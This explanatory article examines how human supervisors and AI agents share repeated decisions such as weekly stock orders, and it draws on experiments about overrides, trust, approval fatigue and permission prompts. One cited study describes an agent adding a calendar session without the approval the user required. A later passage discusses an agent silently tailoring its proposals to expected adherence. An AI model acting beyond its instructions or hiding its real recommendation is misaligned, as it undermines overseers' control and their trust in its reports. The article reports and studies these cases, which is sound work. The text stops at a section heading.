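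The students were also beginners, with more misconceptions to confirm than an experienced manager would have. But an experienced manager can still be wrong about a new product or supplier, and an agent that echoes her view will make it seem better supported than it is.

### What changes over a season

None of these experiments compared a series of linked decisions made with and without the agent's revisions. The applicants in Ma's experiment and the patients in Everett's were separate cases. The tasks in He's experiment had several steps, but participants could override the agent as well as ask it to revise. The students in Bo's experiment worked on code in which earlier changes could affect later ones, but the chatbot only advised them.

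That matters because a gain on separate cases doesn't guarantee a better season. Suppose discussion gives the shop 7 more right orders in every 100, about the gain Ma and colleagues found over explanations alone. In a 50-week season, that is 3.5 more right orders, worth $210 if each avoids a $60 loss. But a single mistaken note, like the one recording a rise in demand to 130, can cost $300 over five orders, more than the season's gain from discussion.

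The discussion could also help far more than in a one-off case. If the manager spends a few minutes in week 1 explaining that a carrier loses one shipment in four, the agent can use that fact all season, and the explanation saves time later. The medical trial couldn't show either effect because the doctors had instructions to start a new conversation for every patient. The applicants were also unrelated, so a fact about one was of little use in judging the next.

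An agent that remembers past discussions is also somewhat less independent. In the medical trial, the AI that gave its answer first had no information about the doctor's opinions. In the shop, the agent makes its proposal first every Monday, but its notes may include what the manager told it the week before, so her opinion can shape the proposal before she has said anything about this week's order. If she then takes the proposal as confirmation that she was right, she is counting her own opinion twice.

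People may not keep discussing proposals over many cases. In a pilot study by Ma and colleagues, participants assessed eight or ten applicants, and many lost interest after three or four. They still gave their opinions by moving sliders but stopped discussing disagreements with the AI. Reviewing one order a week leaves more time to recover than assessing consecutive cases for an hour, but a manager who oversees 200 products would face the same problem every Monday.

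A direct test would put three groups of managers through the same season, with the same demand and deliveries. The first group could only approve or override each proposal. The second could also comment and have the agent revise the proposal before they decided. The third could comment too, but the agent would receive only a request to look again. If the second group earned more than both of the others over the whole season, the content of the discussion would be the likely reason.

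## Who should have the final say when each decision affects the next?

The classroom experiment in which Baek and colleagues had people manage stock over a whole season comes closest to such a test. The researchers varied who set the orders, and they could compare total profits because everyone who managed a given product faced the same demand. They report no results for orders that the agent revised after hearing from the participant, so the results cover advisory mode and autonomous-with-guidance mode, but not collaborative mode.

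### Three ways to run a season

The 69 participants volunteered and played anonymously, and the game didn't count towards their grades. Each had to manage three products, using real sales figures from the clothing company H&M. Swimwear arrived in the same period the participant ordered it. Blazers and trousers took one period to arrive, but each trouser order had a one in four chance of never arriving.

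The researchers paired products and arrangements at random. Some people didn't finish, which left 187 of a possible 207 seasons. The researchers had registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't pick the most flattering comparison after seeing the results.

All the arrangements used the ordering formula, a fixed rule that turns past demand into an order. It weights every past week equally and doesn't use the calendar or the product description. In one test without humans, average demand doubled from 100 to 200 in period 16, and demand in the first two periods at the new level was 273 and 170. Adding these to 20 earlier figures averaging about 100 raises the formula's estimate only to 111. A language model given the same history raised its forecast to about 220.

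To compare products, Baek and colleagues divided each season's profit by what the shop would have earned if it had served every customer and never had anything left over. No real shop could reach 1 on this scale, and a season that lost money counts as 0.

| Arrangement | Who sets each order | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula and model, no human | Model | 0.482 |
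| Formula advises (advisory) | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula and model advise (advisory) | Person | 0.534 |
| Person can guide the model every four periods (autonomous-with-guidance) | Model | 0.464 |

These averages could mislead if good players happened to get the model's advice on an easy product. A regression corrects for this by splitting each result into four parts:

profit = person's usual level + product's usual level + effect of the arrangement + chance

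With this correction, adding the model's advice to the formula's raised profit by 0.0675, or nearly 7 points on a scale of 100. The standard error was 0.0185, which gives a range of about 3 to 10 points for the true gain. Participants also did 7.2 points better with the model's advice than when they could only guide the model. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.00025 in a one-sided test and p = 0.00012 in a two-sided one).

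Both the formula and the model earned more when a person made the final decision than when they ran by themselves (p = 0.0098 for the formula and p = 0.000009 for the model).

The gains from the model and the person partly overlapped, though. Adding a person to the formula raised average profit by 9 points, and adding the model raised it by 10.6. Adding both raised it by 15.8 points, less than the 19.6-point sum of the separate gains.

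The model earned 0.464 with a person guiding it and 0.482 with nobody involved, so there is no sign that the guidance helped. Baek and colleagues report no test of the difference, which could be due to chance.

### When participants changed the model's order

The model did better when a person could change its orders, so the gain must have come from her changes. Baek and colleagues averaged these changes for each product and period, and three patterns stood out.

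Participants often departed from the model's recommendation right after a spike in demand, which suggests they thought the model had responded to it wrongly. In summer, they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. In the later periods, they kept ordering more trousers than it recommended, because some shipments had disappeared but were still recorded as on the way.

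The language model sometimes treated the missing shipments as lost, but at other times it followed the formula. A participant who noticed the problem could order more that week, but the larger order didn't include her reason, so she might have to make the same correction again the next week. She might have had to explain the problem only once to an agent that revised after hearing her reason, though the experiment has no results on this.

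Participants gained overall, but the averages don't show which changes helped. Some of their reactions to a spike were probably demand chasing, a mistake that language models also make. Baek and colleagues compare people and models to co-pilots who reason in the same way but don't always make the same mistakes, which fits the overlap in their contributions.

People who could only give guidance had noticed the same things, and told the model about falling demand, blazer seasons and missing trousers. One wrote "be very aggressive since very few orders are arriving". The model then had to turn "very aggressive" into a number of units, and the participant had to wait four periods to correct it. Her knowledge was probably as good as that of the people who set their own orders, but much of it seems not to have influenced the order.

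### What the comparison can't separate

The model's advice combined a rationale with a second recommended quantity, and the quantity alone may have produced most of the advice's effect. To test this, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the quantity without the rationale.

The comparison with guidance has a similar problem. People who guided the model lost control of individual orders, but they also gave input only a quarter as often, and in words instead of numbers. If they could have commented every period, the model might have caught up even without giving them the final say. The result therefore favours frequent, exact and binding input over occasional general advice, but doesn't show which of those differences mattered.

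Baek and colleagues warn that their ranking depends on the technology. A stronger model, a better way of turning a person's intentions into orders, or more frequent and structured guidance could narrow the gap between the two arrangements or reverse it. In their tests without humans, on 1,320 ordering problems, the combination of formula and model earned 0.538 with Gemini 3 Flash, 0.514 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.461 with GPT-5 Mini. Changing the model could therefore make as much difference as changing who had the final say. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

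The game was also easier than running a shop in that it told participants how many customers had come even when the shelf was empty, whereas a real shop may know only what it sold. Because a losing season counted as 0 however large the loss, the averages can't show whether an arrangement occasionally led to very large losses.

### Who gains from working with the model?

Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than the better of the two alone. For a whole group, it is

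group gain = average of the teams − the larger of (average of the people, result of the AI)

In the classroom experiment, people with the model's advice averaged 0.534. Taking the better of the people's average and the model's result for each product improves this to 0.484, a gain of about 10 percent that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001).

A group can show a gain like this even if nobody works well with the model. Suppose the model earns 50. Half the people would earn 30 alone and the other half 60, for an average of 45. With the model's advice, the weaker half copy it and earn 50, while the stronger half ignore it and earn 60. The average rises to 55, which is more than the model's 50 and the 45 people would average alone. But nobody earned more than both the model and what they would have earned alone.

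To rule this out, Baek and colleagues also define complementarity for one person:

personal gain = her result with the AI − the larger of (her result without it, result of the AI)

The estimated average personal gain was 0.019 (p = 0.064), so the evidence for it is fairly weak. The estimate also means that about 60 percent of the group's gain could have come from leaving each product to whichever was better at it, the person or the model. That would still be useful to a shop that knew in advance which one to choose.

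An average gain per person could come from a few people who benefited a lot or many who benefited a little. The researchers couldn't directly count how many people benefited, because nobody managed the same product both with and without the model. But they proved that they could calculate a minimum for that number from two separate groups, one with the model and one without.

Here is an invented example. The model alone earns 50. Ten people manage a season without it, and wherever someone earned less than 50, we replace her result with 50, since she could have left the job to the model. Another ten people manage the same season with its advice. The table shows what share of each group ended up at or below a given profit:

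| Profit | Better of person and model | Person with the model's advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 54 or less | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 57 or less | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| 61 or less | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 66 or less | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

In the row for 57, if the two groups are alike, 70 percent of people would have earned 57 or less by taking the better of their own result and the model's. With the model's advice, only 20 percent earned 57 or less. Even if all of that 20 percent were among those 70 percent, the other 50 percent must have earned more than 57 because they worked with the model, so at least half the people gained.

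The two middle columns are cumulative distributions, which give the share of people at or below each level. The minimum is the largest gap between them:

share who gain ≥ largest value of (share at or below a profit without the advice − share at or below it with the advice)

This holds whatever the shape of the distributions, and no method could guarantee a higher minimum from the same two columns. The true share may be much higher, but the bound doesn't show how the others fare. In the example, two people in ten earned 50 or less with the model's advice, and if either earned under 50, that person would have earned more by letting the model place the orders.

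In the classroom experiment, Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 20.3 percent of people gained, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14.7 to 32.9 percent.

The estimate is probably too high, because there were only about 62 seasons under each arrangement. Even if two groups of 62 results came from the same population, their largest gap in the hoped-for direction would average about 10 points by chance, and a gap of 20 points would occur slightly less than one time in ten. Like the average personal gain, the estimate is fairly weak evidence.

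In all these calculations, the person "without the AI" still had the formula's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already work this way. The results show what a language model adds for someone who has a formula, but not how either would compare with a manager using only her own judgment.

### Why not ask people before and after?

In a one-off task, a researcher can measure how much each person gains from an AI's advice by asking them 30 questions, each before and after they see the advice. When decisions are linked, the advice in one week affects the question in the next. Suppose a participant follows the advice for six weeks while a growing number of lost trousers are still recorded as stock on the way. In week 7 her shelf is empty, and she writes down an order of 250 before seeing that week's advice. Without any advice from the start, she might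 have written off the missing trousers in week 3 and never needed such a large order. The earlier advice helped create the situation she was responding to, so her order of 250 doesn't show what she would have done on her own.

Having her play the same season twice doesn't solve this, because she would remember the demand. A language model carries no memory from one run to the next, so Baek and colleagues could run it 100 times on each product and average the results. With people, researchers have to compare one group with another, which takes many more participants and can only give the kind of minimum described above.

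It's also risky to judge an override by what happens next. A manager who orders extra blazers in August will look wrong in September if they sit in the storeroom, and right in October when they sell. If she then runs short in November, any of several earlier orders could be the cause. Only the season's total profit counts all of these effects, and it gives only one result per person, whereas an experiment with one-off decisions gives 30.

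### Letting the agent limit the choices

In the most profitable arrangement of the classroom experiment, the person could order any quantity. In the wildfire game that Straitouri and colleagues designed, an AI agent removed some moves from the list, and the player had to choose from the rest. The game is closest to advisory mode, except that the player couldn't override the agent by choosing a move it had removed.

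The 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds on a map of 10 by 10 squares. At each step, the player put out the fire in one square. The other burning squares could spread the fire to healthy neighbours, and each burned out after three steps. The score was the number of healthy squares left at the end, so putting out the wrong fire early could let a large part of the forest burn.

The agent, which had learned the game by trial and error, rated every burning square. The software scaled the ratings from 0 to 1, with the best square at 1, and kept every square within a set margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1, it would keep a square rated 0.93 and normally drop one rated 0.8. The player had almost no choice when the margin was 0 and could choose any burning square when it was 1.

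People choosing from the agent's lists did best at a margin of around 0.1, where they outperformed unaided players by about 30 percent and the agent by 2.31 percent. The researchers counted squares lost to fire, so these people lost about 98 squares for every 100 the agent lost.

That is a small improvement, and the researchers found the best margin by trying dozens of them. The lead of the highest of many averages is usually partly due to luck. This one probably isn't all luck, because the difference from the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and several margins gave better results than the agent, but the true gain may be smaller than 2.31 percent.

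The lists mean the player doesn't have to judge when to trust the agent, which people often do badly. She can't make the mistakes the agent rates as worst, and she still decides the close calls. This worked in a game where the player and the agent could both see the whole map. In the shop, the supervisor's most valuable corrections come from facts the agent doesn't have. When the carrier lost 100 units, the agent proposed ordering 30, but the right order was 130. A list of quantities the agent rated nearly as good as 30 would probably have left out 130. A company that used such lists for ordering would have to let the supervisor correct the agent's facts and get a new list.

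The company would also have to find the right margin. In principle, the best margin can't do worse than the person or the agent alone, because at each end of the scale one of them decides alone. Straitouri and colleagues developed a search method that tests a few widely spaced margins, drops those that fall well short of the best, and looks more closely around the rest. In one run on the study's data, they allowed it 30,000 games. A shop with one 50-week season a year could run that many only in a simulation, and the simulated managers would have to choose as real ones do.

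### How unusual are these results?

Both experiments found complementarity, but most experiments don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

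The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
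|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review will often overrule the AI when it is right.

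This is a reason to be cautious about giving a person the final say over an agent that is clearly better than she is. But because nearly all the systems gave the human the final say, the analysis can't show what would have happened otherwise. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their combinations did 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments can't show whether dividing the task helps or hurts.

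By this pattern, both the ordering game and the fire game should have shown losses, because the model managed stock slightly better than people with the formula and the fire agent played much better than people. The ordering game may not have shown a loss because the difference was small. Bansal and colleagues also chose tasks at which people and the AI did about equally well and found that people with the AI's advice could beat either alone. In the fire game, the lists prevented players from overruling a better agent in the wrong places. But such reasons are easy to find afterwards, and the results in the analysis varied so widely that a few exceptions are to be expected.

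Another possible reason is that players of both games could see how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after they decided. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. The table gives their estimates of how the combination compared with the better of the two alone:

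| Results included | With feedback on outcomes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 estimate is clearly different from zero. The +0.30 estimate is based on just 24 results, and no experiment compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap between the estimates. Still, the idea makes sense, because a supervisor who never learns which proposals were wrong can't learn which rationales to distrust.

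Berger and colleagues add that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder, and much of the feedback from weekly ordering is late or noisy. A shop could give its manager clearer feedback by rerunning last season with the agent ordering alone. As long as customers' demand didn't depend on how much the shop had ordered, the software could work out what the agent would have earned alone and compare that with what it and the manager earned together. The software would need an estimate of how many customers had found the shelf empty. It would also have to keep this season's notes out of the agent's memory, or the agent would place last spring's orders using what it learned in the autumn.

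## How do trust and overrides change over repeated rounds?

After working with the agent for half a season, a manager treats its proposals differently than she did in week 1. She has seen some orders turn out well and others badly, and approving them has become routine. Her trust in the agent and her reliance on it can change separately. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. A manager with 200 orders to review on a Monday may therefore approve more of them without trusting the agent any more than before.

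The easiest thing to track is how often she overrides the agent, but a low rate can mean two very different things:

override rate = (share of proposals that are wrong × share of those she catches) + (share that are right × share of those she overrides anyway)

Two managers can override the same share of proposals but miss very different numbers of errors. Suppose one manager's agent is right 98 percent of the time, and she catches every error. Another manager's agent is right only 80 percent of the time, and he catches one error in ten. If neither overrides a correct order, both override 2 percent of proposals, but the second manager lets through 18 wrong orders in every hundred. To tell them apart, someone has to check a sample of the approved orders or plant some known errors.

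### Trust after a visible mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, each participant saw forecasts made by the algorithm, the person, both or neither. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The choice covered all the later forecasts, so it resembles deciding whether to use an agent at all more than overriding a single proposal.

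This is a problem for an ordering agent because a good order often looks bad afterwards. In the invented shop, the formula is designed to provide enough stock in 80 percent of weeks, so the shelf should run empty about one week in five even if every order is right. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one empty shelf in the first ten weeks is 89 percent. A manager who counts every empty shelf as the agent's mistake will soon lose trust in the agent, even if all its orders were right.

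Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. They cite experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues in which participants agreed with the same argument more when it came from an "expert system" than from a human, and kept this preference after seeing the system make a mistake.

The two results may differ because people compared the algorithm with different things. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, point out that Logg and colleagues also found that people, especially experts, favoured their own judgment over advice from an algorithm or another person. A shop manager is an expert who compares the agent with herself, so I expect her to lean towards scepticism.

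As people learn a task, they can also have good reason to rely less on advice. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) tested advisory mode in a repeated market game where participants chose how much to produce. They followed the algorithm's recommendations at first, then adjusted the quantities as they came to understand the game. But when the algorithm tended to recommend low quantities, participants produced too little for a competitive market throughout the game. They may not have wanted to stop, since producing less earned them higher profits.

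A supervisor's own overrides can also prevent her from learning how good the agent is. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in which a decision maker must act to find out whether a machine was right. For example, a doctor who skips a biopsy that the machine recommended gets no test result to compare with the recommendation. In some situations, even a perfectly rational person never learns the machine's accuracy and keeps overruling it indefinitely. Similarly, if the shop's manager cancels every order for a new colour of blazer, she never finds out whether it would have sold.

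### Acting without permission

An agent can lose trust even when its work contains no errors. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) asked 30 students and professionals to read invented records of an agent at work and imagine being its user. In one record, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent always to ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2 the agent asks, gets approval and adds the session. On day 4 it adds a session without asking, then reports what it did. The session causes no conflict and contains no error.

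Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. Other records covered the opposite fault, in which the agent kept asking although the user had told it to go ahead. These are the average changes from one rating to the next:

| The agent's behaviour | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Respected the user's preference both times | +0.17 |
| Respected it, then ignored it | −1.86 |
| Ignored it, then respected it | +1.27 |
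| Ignored it both times | −0.44 |

When the agent respected the preference, ignored it and then respected it again, average trust ended at 3.43, one point below where it began, even though participants rated the agent's last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness.

Slow recovery of trust can be rational. Suppose a supervisor is 90 percent sure that her agent is reliable and follows an instruction 99 percent of the time. She thinks that otherwise it is unreliable and follows the instruction 60 percent of the time. After one violation, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence that the agent is reliable to 18 percent. One correct action raises it only to 27 percent, and it takes eight in a row to bring it back above 90. An empty shelf is much weaker evidence of unreliability than a violation, because even a reliable agent will sometimes leave a shelf empty but should almost never ignore a clear instruction.

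Participants minded an unauthorised action more than an unnecessary question. When the user had asked for approval first, participants chose an agent that asked but did slightly flawed work over one that did perfect work without asking 68 percent of the time. When the user had told the agent to go ahead alone, they chose an agent that did so with slightly flawed work over one that asked anyway and did perfect work only 15 percent of the time. Too many questions could still reduce trust. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice".

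Acceptance also depended on timing. Participants accepted correct but unrequested help in 27 percent of cases when it competed with work the user was already doing, and in 98 percent when the agent did it overnight, even though they would have to correct the result in the morning. For the shop, this suggests having proposals ready before the manager sits down to review orders, rather than sending them while she is serving customers.

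None of the study's participants had worked with the agent or had anything to lose. At least one survey page also reminded them of their earlier trust rating, which may have encouraged them to report a change. The study measured only stated trust, so it can't show whether participants would have overridden the agent more often afterwards.

### Does being heard raise trust?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey again had participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, but let some of them modify the algorithm's forecasts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and how much they could change them made little difference. They also forecast better as a result, presumably because the algorithm was more accurate than they were and the limits on changes kept their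 forecasts close to its own.

A small amount of control made people use the algorithm more, and their results improved mainly because of its forecasts, not their changes. The same approach would work badly in the shop. If the manager could change each order by at most five units, she might accept the agent more readily, and in most weeks the limit would do little harm. But it would have left her almost unable to act on her news of the lost shipment.

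Giving people a say doesn't always raise their trust, either. In the graduate admissions experiment, discussion improved decisions but lowered trust in the AI, and He and colleagues found that letting people intervene made no significant difference to trust. Willingness to use a system, trust in it and decision quality can move in different directions, so a company that introduces a feedback box should measure all three.

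None of these experiments distinguished between an agent that uses feedback and one that only thanks the supervisor for it. A supervisor might notice the difference over a season, but not in a single session.

### Approval by habit

Most of the evidence on how people behave after approving hundreds of actions comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

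According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Like any low override rate, this could reflect sound proposals or careless review, and most commands are probably harmless. A more informative test by a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fifty isn't many, since developers can face dozens or hundreds of such prompts a day.

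The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so developers at work may be more careful. People who click through quickly see more prompts, so the decline may also be partly due to who reached 50. Anthropic published the figures to promote a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. Even the early figure means about five in six testers approved something they should have stopped.

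Many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. As of June 2026, half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 62 percent of users had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A more favourable reading of this change is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 percent. These users are moving towards autonomous-with-guidance mode.

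The Decoder plays down the increase, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they still interrupt only 9 percent of turns. Part of the increase could also come from users switching off the prompts, since they then have to interrupt if they want to object. But this can't easily explain all of it. If sessions were equally long and habits within each setting stayed the same, going from 20 to 40 percent automatic sessions would produce the whole increase only if users interrupted 21 percent of turns in automatic sessions and 1 percent in the others. Experienced users probably do interrupt more often in at least one of the two settings.

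But people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the start rather than changed with experience, and they may give the agent harder work. Anthropic also notes that the product originally required manual approval by default, so some users may have been adjusting it to preferences they already had. Interruptions also don't show whether the user was right to interrupt.

Users review some decisions much more closely than others. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may often reject a plan to request changes, not because it contains an error, but the gap suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. Developers have opinions about the choices in a plan, and changing it before the work begins takes little effort.

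Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their stages of supervision to developers' discussions on Reddit. Developers put more effort into planning and gave some of the checking to other agents. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't show that these developers began by checking every step.

People might pay more attention if they are asked less often. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested advisory mode on separate risk predictions and found that people responded more to an algorithm's advice the less often they received it. But responding to advice is different from checking it, and a manager who sees only a few proposals might also follow a bad one more readily. A shop that asks its manager to approve only unusual orders should therefore still plant an occasional wrong order to see whether she catches it.

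### When overrides help

Supervisors who often override an agent can make its decisions worse. In a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71 percent of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. However, overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were growing and lowered it for products in decline. A new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so the merchant's knowledge is more useful.

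Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied planners who adjusted computer forecasts at supply-chain companies. The effect on accuracy varied by company and with the size and direction of the adjustment. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it, and upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones. Planners probably make large changes for a specific reason, such as a lost customer, but may change a forecast by a few units mainly because they want to contribute.

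Sun and colleagues (2022) studied Alibaba warehouse workers who packed orders with an algorithm recommending box sizes. The algorithm didn't account for which items could be folded or squeezed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than recommended. They also sometimes chose a larger one, which Sun and colleagues suspect saved packing effort at the company's expense. A worker's reasons for overriding the algorithm could therefore be good or bad, depending on the order.

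All three field studies tested advisory mode with systems that couldn't ask why a supervisor had overridden them. Their results fit a pattern in which overrides help when the supervisor has relevant information that the system lacks. In the inventory experiment, too, participants profitably corrected the model's orders after noticing missing shipments.

In the invented shop, a few informed overrides can make up for the losses from many uninformed ones. If the manager overrides 71 percent of proposals in a 50-week season, she makes about 36 overrides. Suppose an informed override gains $250, as the one based on the carrier's phone call did, and an uninformed one costs $60. She breaks even if 7 of the 36 are informed. With fewer, she would earn more by approving everything.

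Language-model agents have the same gaps in knowledge. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent at the Chinese technology company Tencent that diagnoses problems in recommendation systems and drafts changes to their settings. An operator accepts or rejects each change. The builders kept this review partly because some proposals made sense on their own but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see. Operators also based decisions on upcoming campaigns or regulatory freezes that nobody had recorded for the agent.

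The agent also had information that the operators lacked. It found an item whose actual weight in the system was 67 times lower than the value on the operators' screens. The approval process had been tested only in a 16-run pilot with test users, so there is no measure of how often the operators' decisions were right.

Private information helps only if the supervisor knows how to use it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. The participants tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they knew something useful. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information and not closely enough when they had none. This raised their prediction error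 by 20 to 61 percent.

Suppose the shop's agent predicts demand of 100 units each week, and the manager's instinct is always to add 20. In an ordinary week she thinks of 120, averages that with the agent's 100 and predicts 110, which is 10 too high. In another week she knows that a hotel will buy 30 extra units, so she thinks of 150 and averages again to get 125. The right prediction is 130, the agent's 100 plus the 30 it didn't know about. She should have ignored her instinct in both weeks and added the hotel's order in full.

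In the experiments, telling people which facts the algorithm used, even without explaining how it used them, reduced prediction error by 25 percent. Getting them to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information reduced it by 34 percent. The shop's agent could do both by listing the facts it used and then asking, "What do you know that isn't on this list, and how many units is it worth?" This is better than asking "How many would you order?", which invites the manager to average.

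These were separate predictions in advisory mode, but the finding helps explain why merchants with expertise could still lose money by overriding so often. They probably didn't have private information about 71 percent of the recommendations.

Radiologists make a related mistake, according to a working paper by Agarwal and colleagues quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). They gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) covers both problems in one theory, in which the value of an AI's help depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows and on how well the person combines the two. An accurate agent that reads only the sales figures the manager has already studied may therefore add very little.

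### Why the best action can be bad advice

If the agent's builder knows that the supervisor will follow only some of its recommendations, it may be a mistake to recommend the best plan. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show why with a simple model of sequential decisions:

what she does = θ × what the agent recommends + (1 − θ) × what she usually does

Here θ is the share of the time she follows the agent. The agent's plan may lead her into an unfamiliar situation, where her usual choice works badly. The paper's example is a doctor who starts a new treatment that she isn't used to prescribing.

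Their numerical example can be adapted to the shop. The agent recommends switching to a cheaper supplier in week 1 and ordering two weeks ahead from week 2 on, because this supplier is slow. The manager usually stays with the old supplier, and the shop earns $500. If she follows both steps, the shop earns $550, but if she switches and then goes back to ordering one week ahead, the shelf stays empty and the shop loses $450.

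average profit = (1 − θ) × $500 + θ² × $550 + θ × (1 − θ) × (−$450)

| How often she follows the agent | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Never | $500 |
| 50% | $275 |
| 90% | $455 |
| 95% | $500 |
| Always | $550 |

A manager who follows the better plan 90 percent of the time earns less than one who never follows it. The agent should recommend staying with the old supplier unless she follows its advice more than 95 percent of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any level of adherence short of perfect, there are problems in which recommending the best plan does arbitrarily worse than the usual practice. They also show how to use standard methods to compute the best recommendation for a given level of adherence, θ.

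Partial adherence can also help if the agent's plan is flawed. Suppose ordering one week ahead suited the new supplier so well that switching and then returning to the old habit earned $1,550. A manager who followed the agent half the time would average $775, more than with either the agent's plan or her usual practice. But if the agent's plan is the best possible one, departing from it can't raise the average. The field studies point to the same condition, since an agent without the supervisor's information doesn't have the best possible plan.

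Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested their method in simulations, but Sun and colleagues tried a simpler version with real workers. They changed the recommended box whenever workers were more than 50 percent likely to override it. Overrides fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

The model treats θ as given and leaves out the supervisor's reasons, which is sensible for a system that can't ask about them. An agent that can converse could present both steps in week 1 and ask whether the manager can order two weeks ahead. If she says her budget is only set a week in advance, the agent learns that its plan won't work and can propose the old supplier instead.

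The agent should also tell her that the new supplier would earn more if she could order earlier. If the agent silently adjusted its proposals to match what it expected her to do, she would never learn that a change to the budget was worth $50. The log of first proposals would also no longer record what the agent thought best, so the shop couldn't use it to work out which of her overrides had helped.

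## When should an agent advise, revise with the supervisor, or act under guidance?

The choice of mode determines whether the supervisor can stop an error before it takes effect, and how much of her time that protection costs. The three modes also call for different records and tend to go wrong in different ways:

| | Advisory | Collaborative | Autonomous-with-guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the action? | The supervisor | The agent proposes and revises, and the supervisor must consent | The agent |
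| When does she speak? | At every decision, by choosing | At every decision, before the agent acts | Now and then |
| What if she is silent? | Nothing happens | The action waits, or a default she approved earlier goes ahead | The agent carries on |
| What should the log contain? | The recommendation and the final action | The first proposal, her feedback, the revision and the final action | Every action, her guidance and how the agent interpreted it |
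| What typically goes wrong? | She overrides good advice or follows bad advice | The agent gives in to a bad objection, or she approves by habit | One mistake affects many decisions before she notices |

The log should include the agent's first proposal because the final action reflects the work of everyone involved. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks and a separate program checked the plans. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After it revised the plans the program rejected, 88 were valid. Someone who saw only the final plans might decide that the agent no longer needed checking, but without the checks it would get only 40 right.

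### What favours each mode

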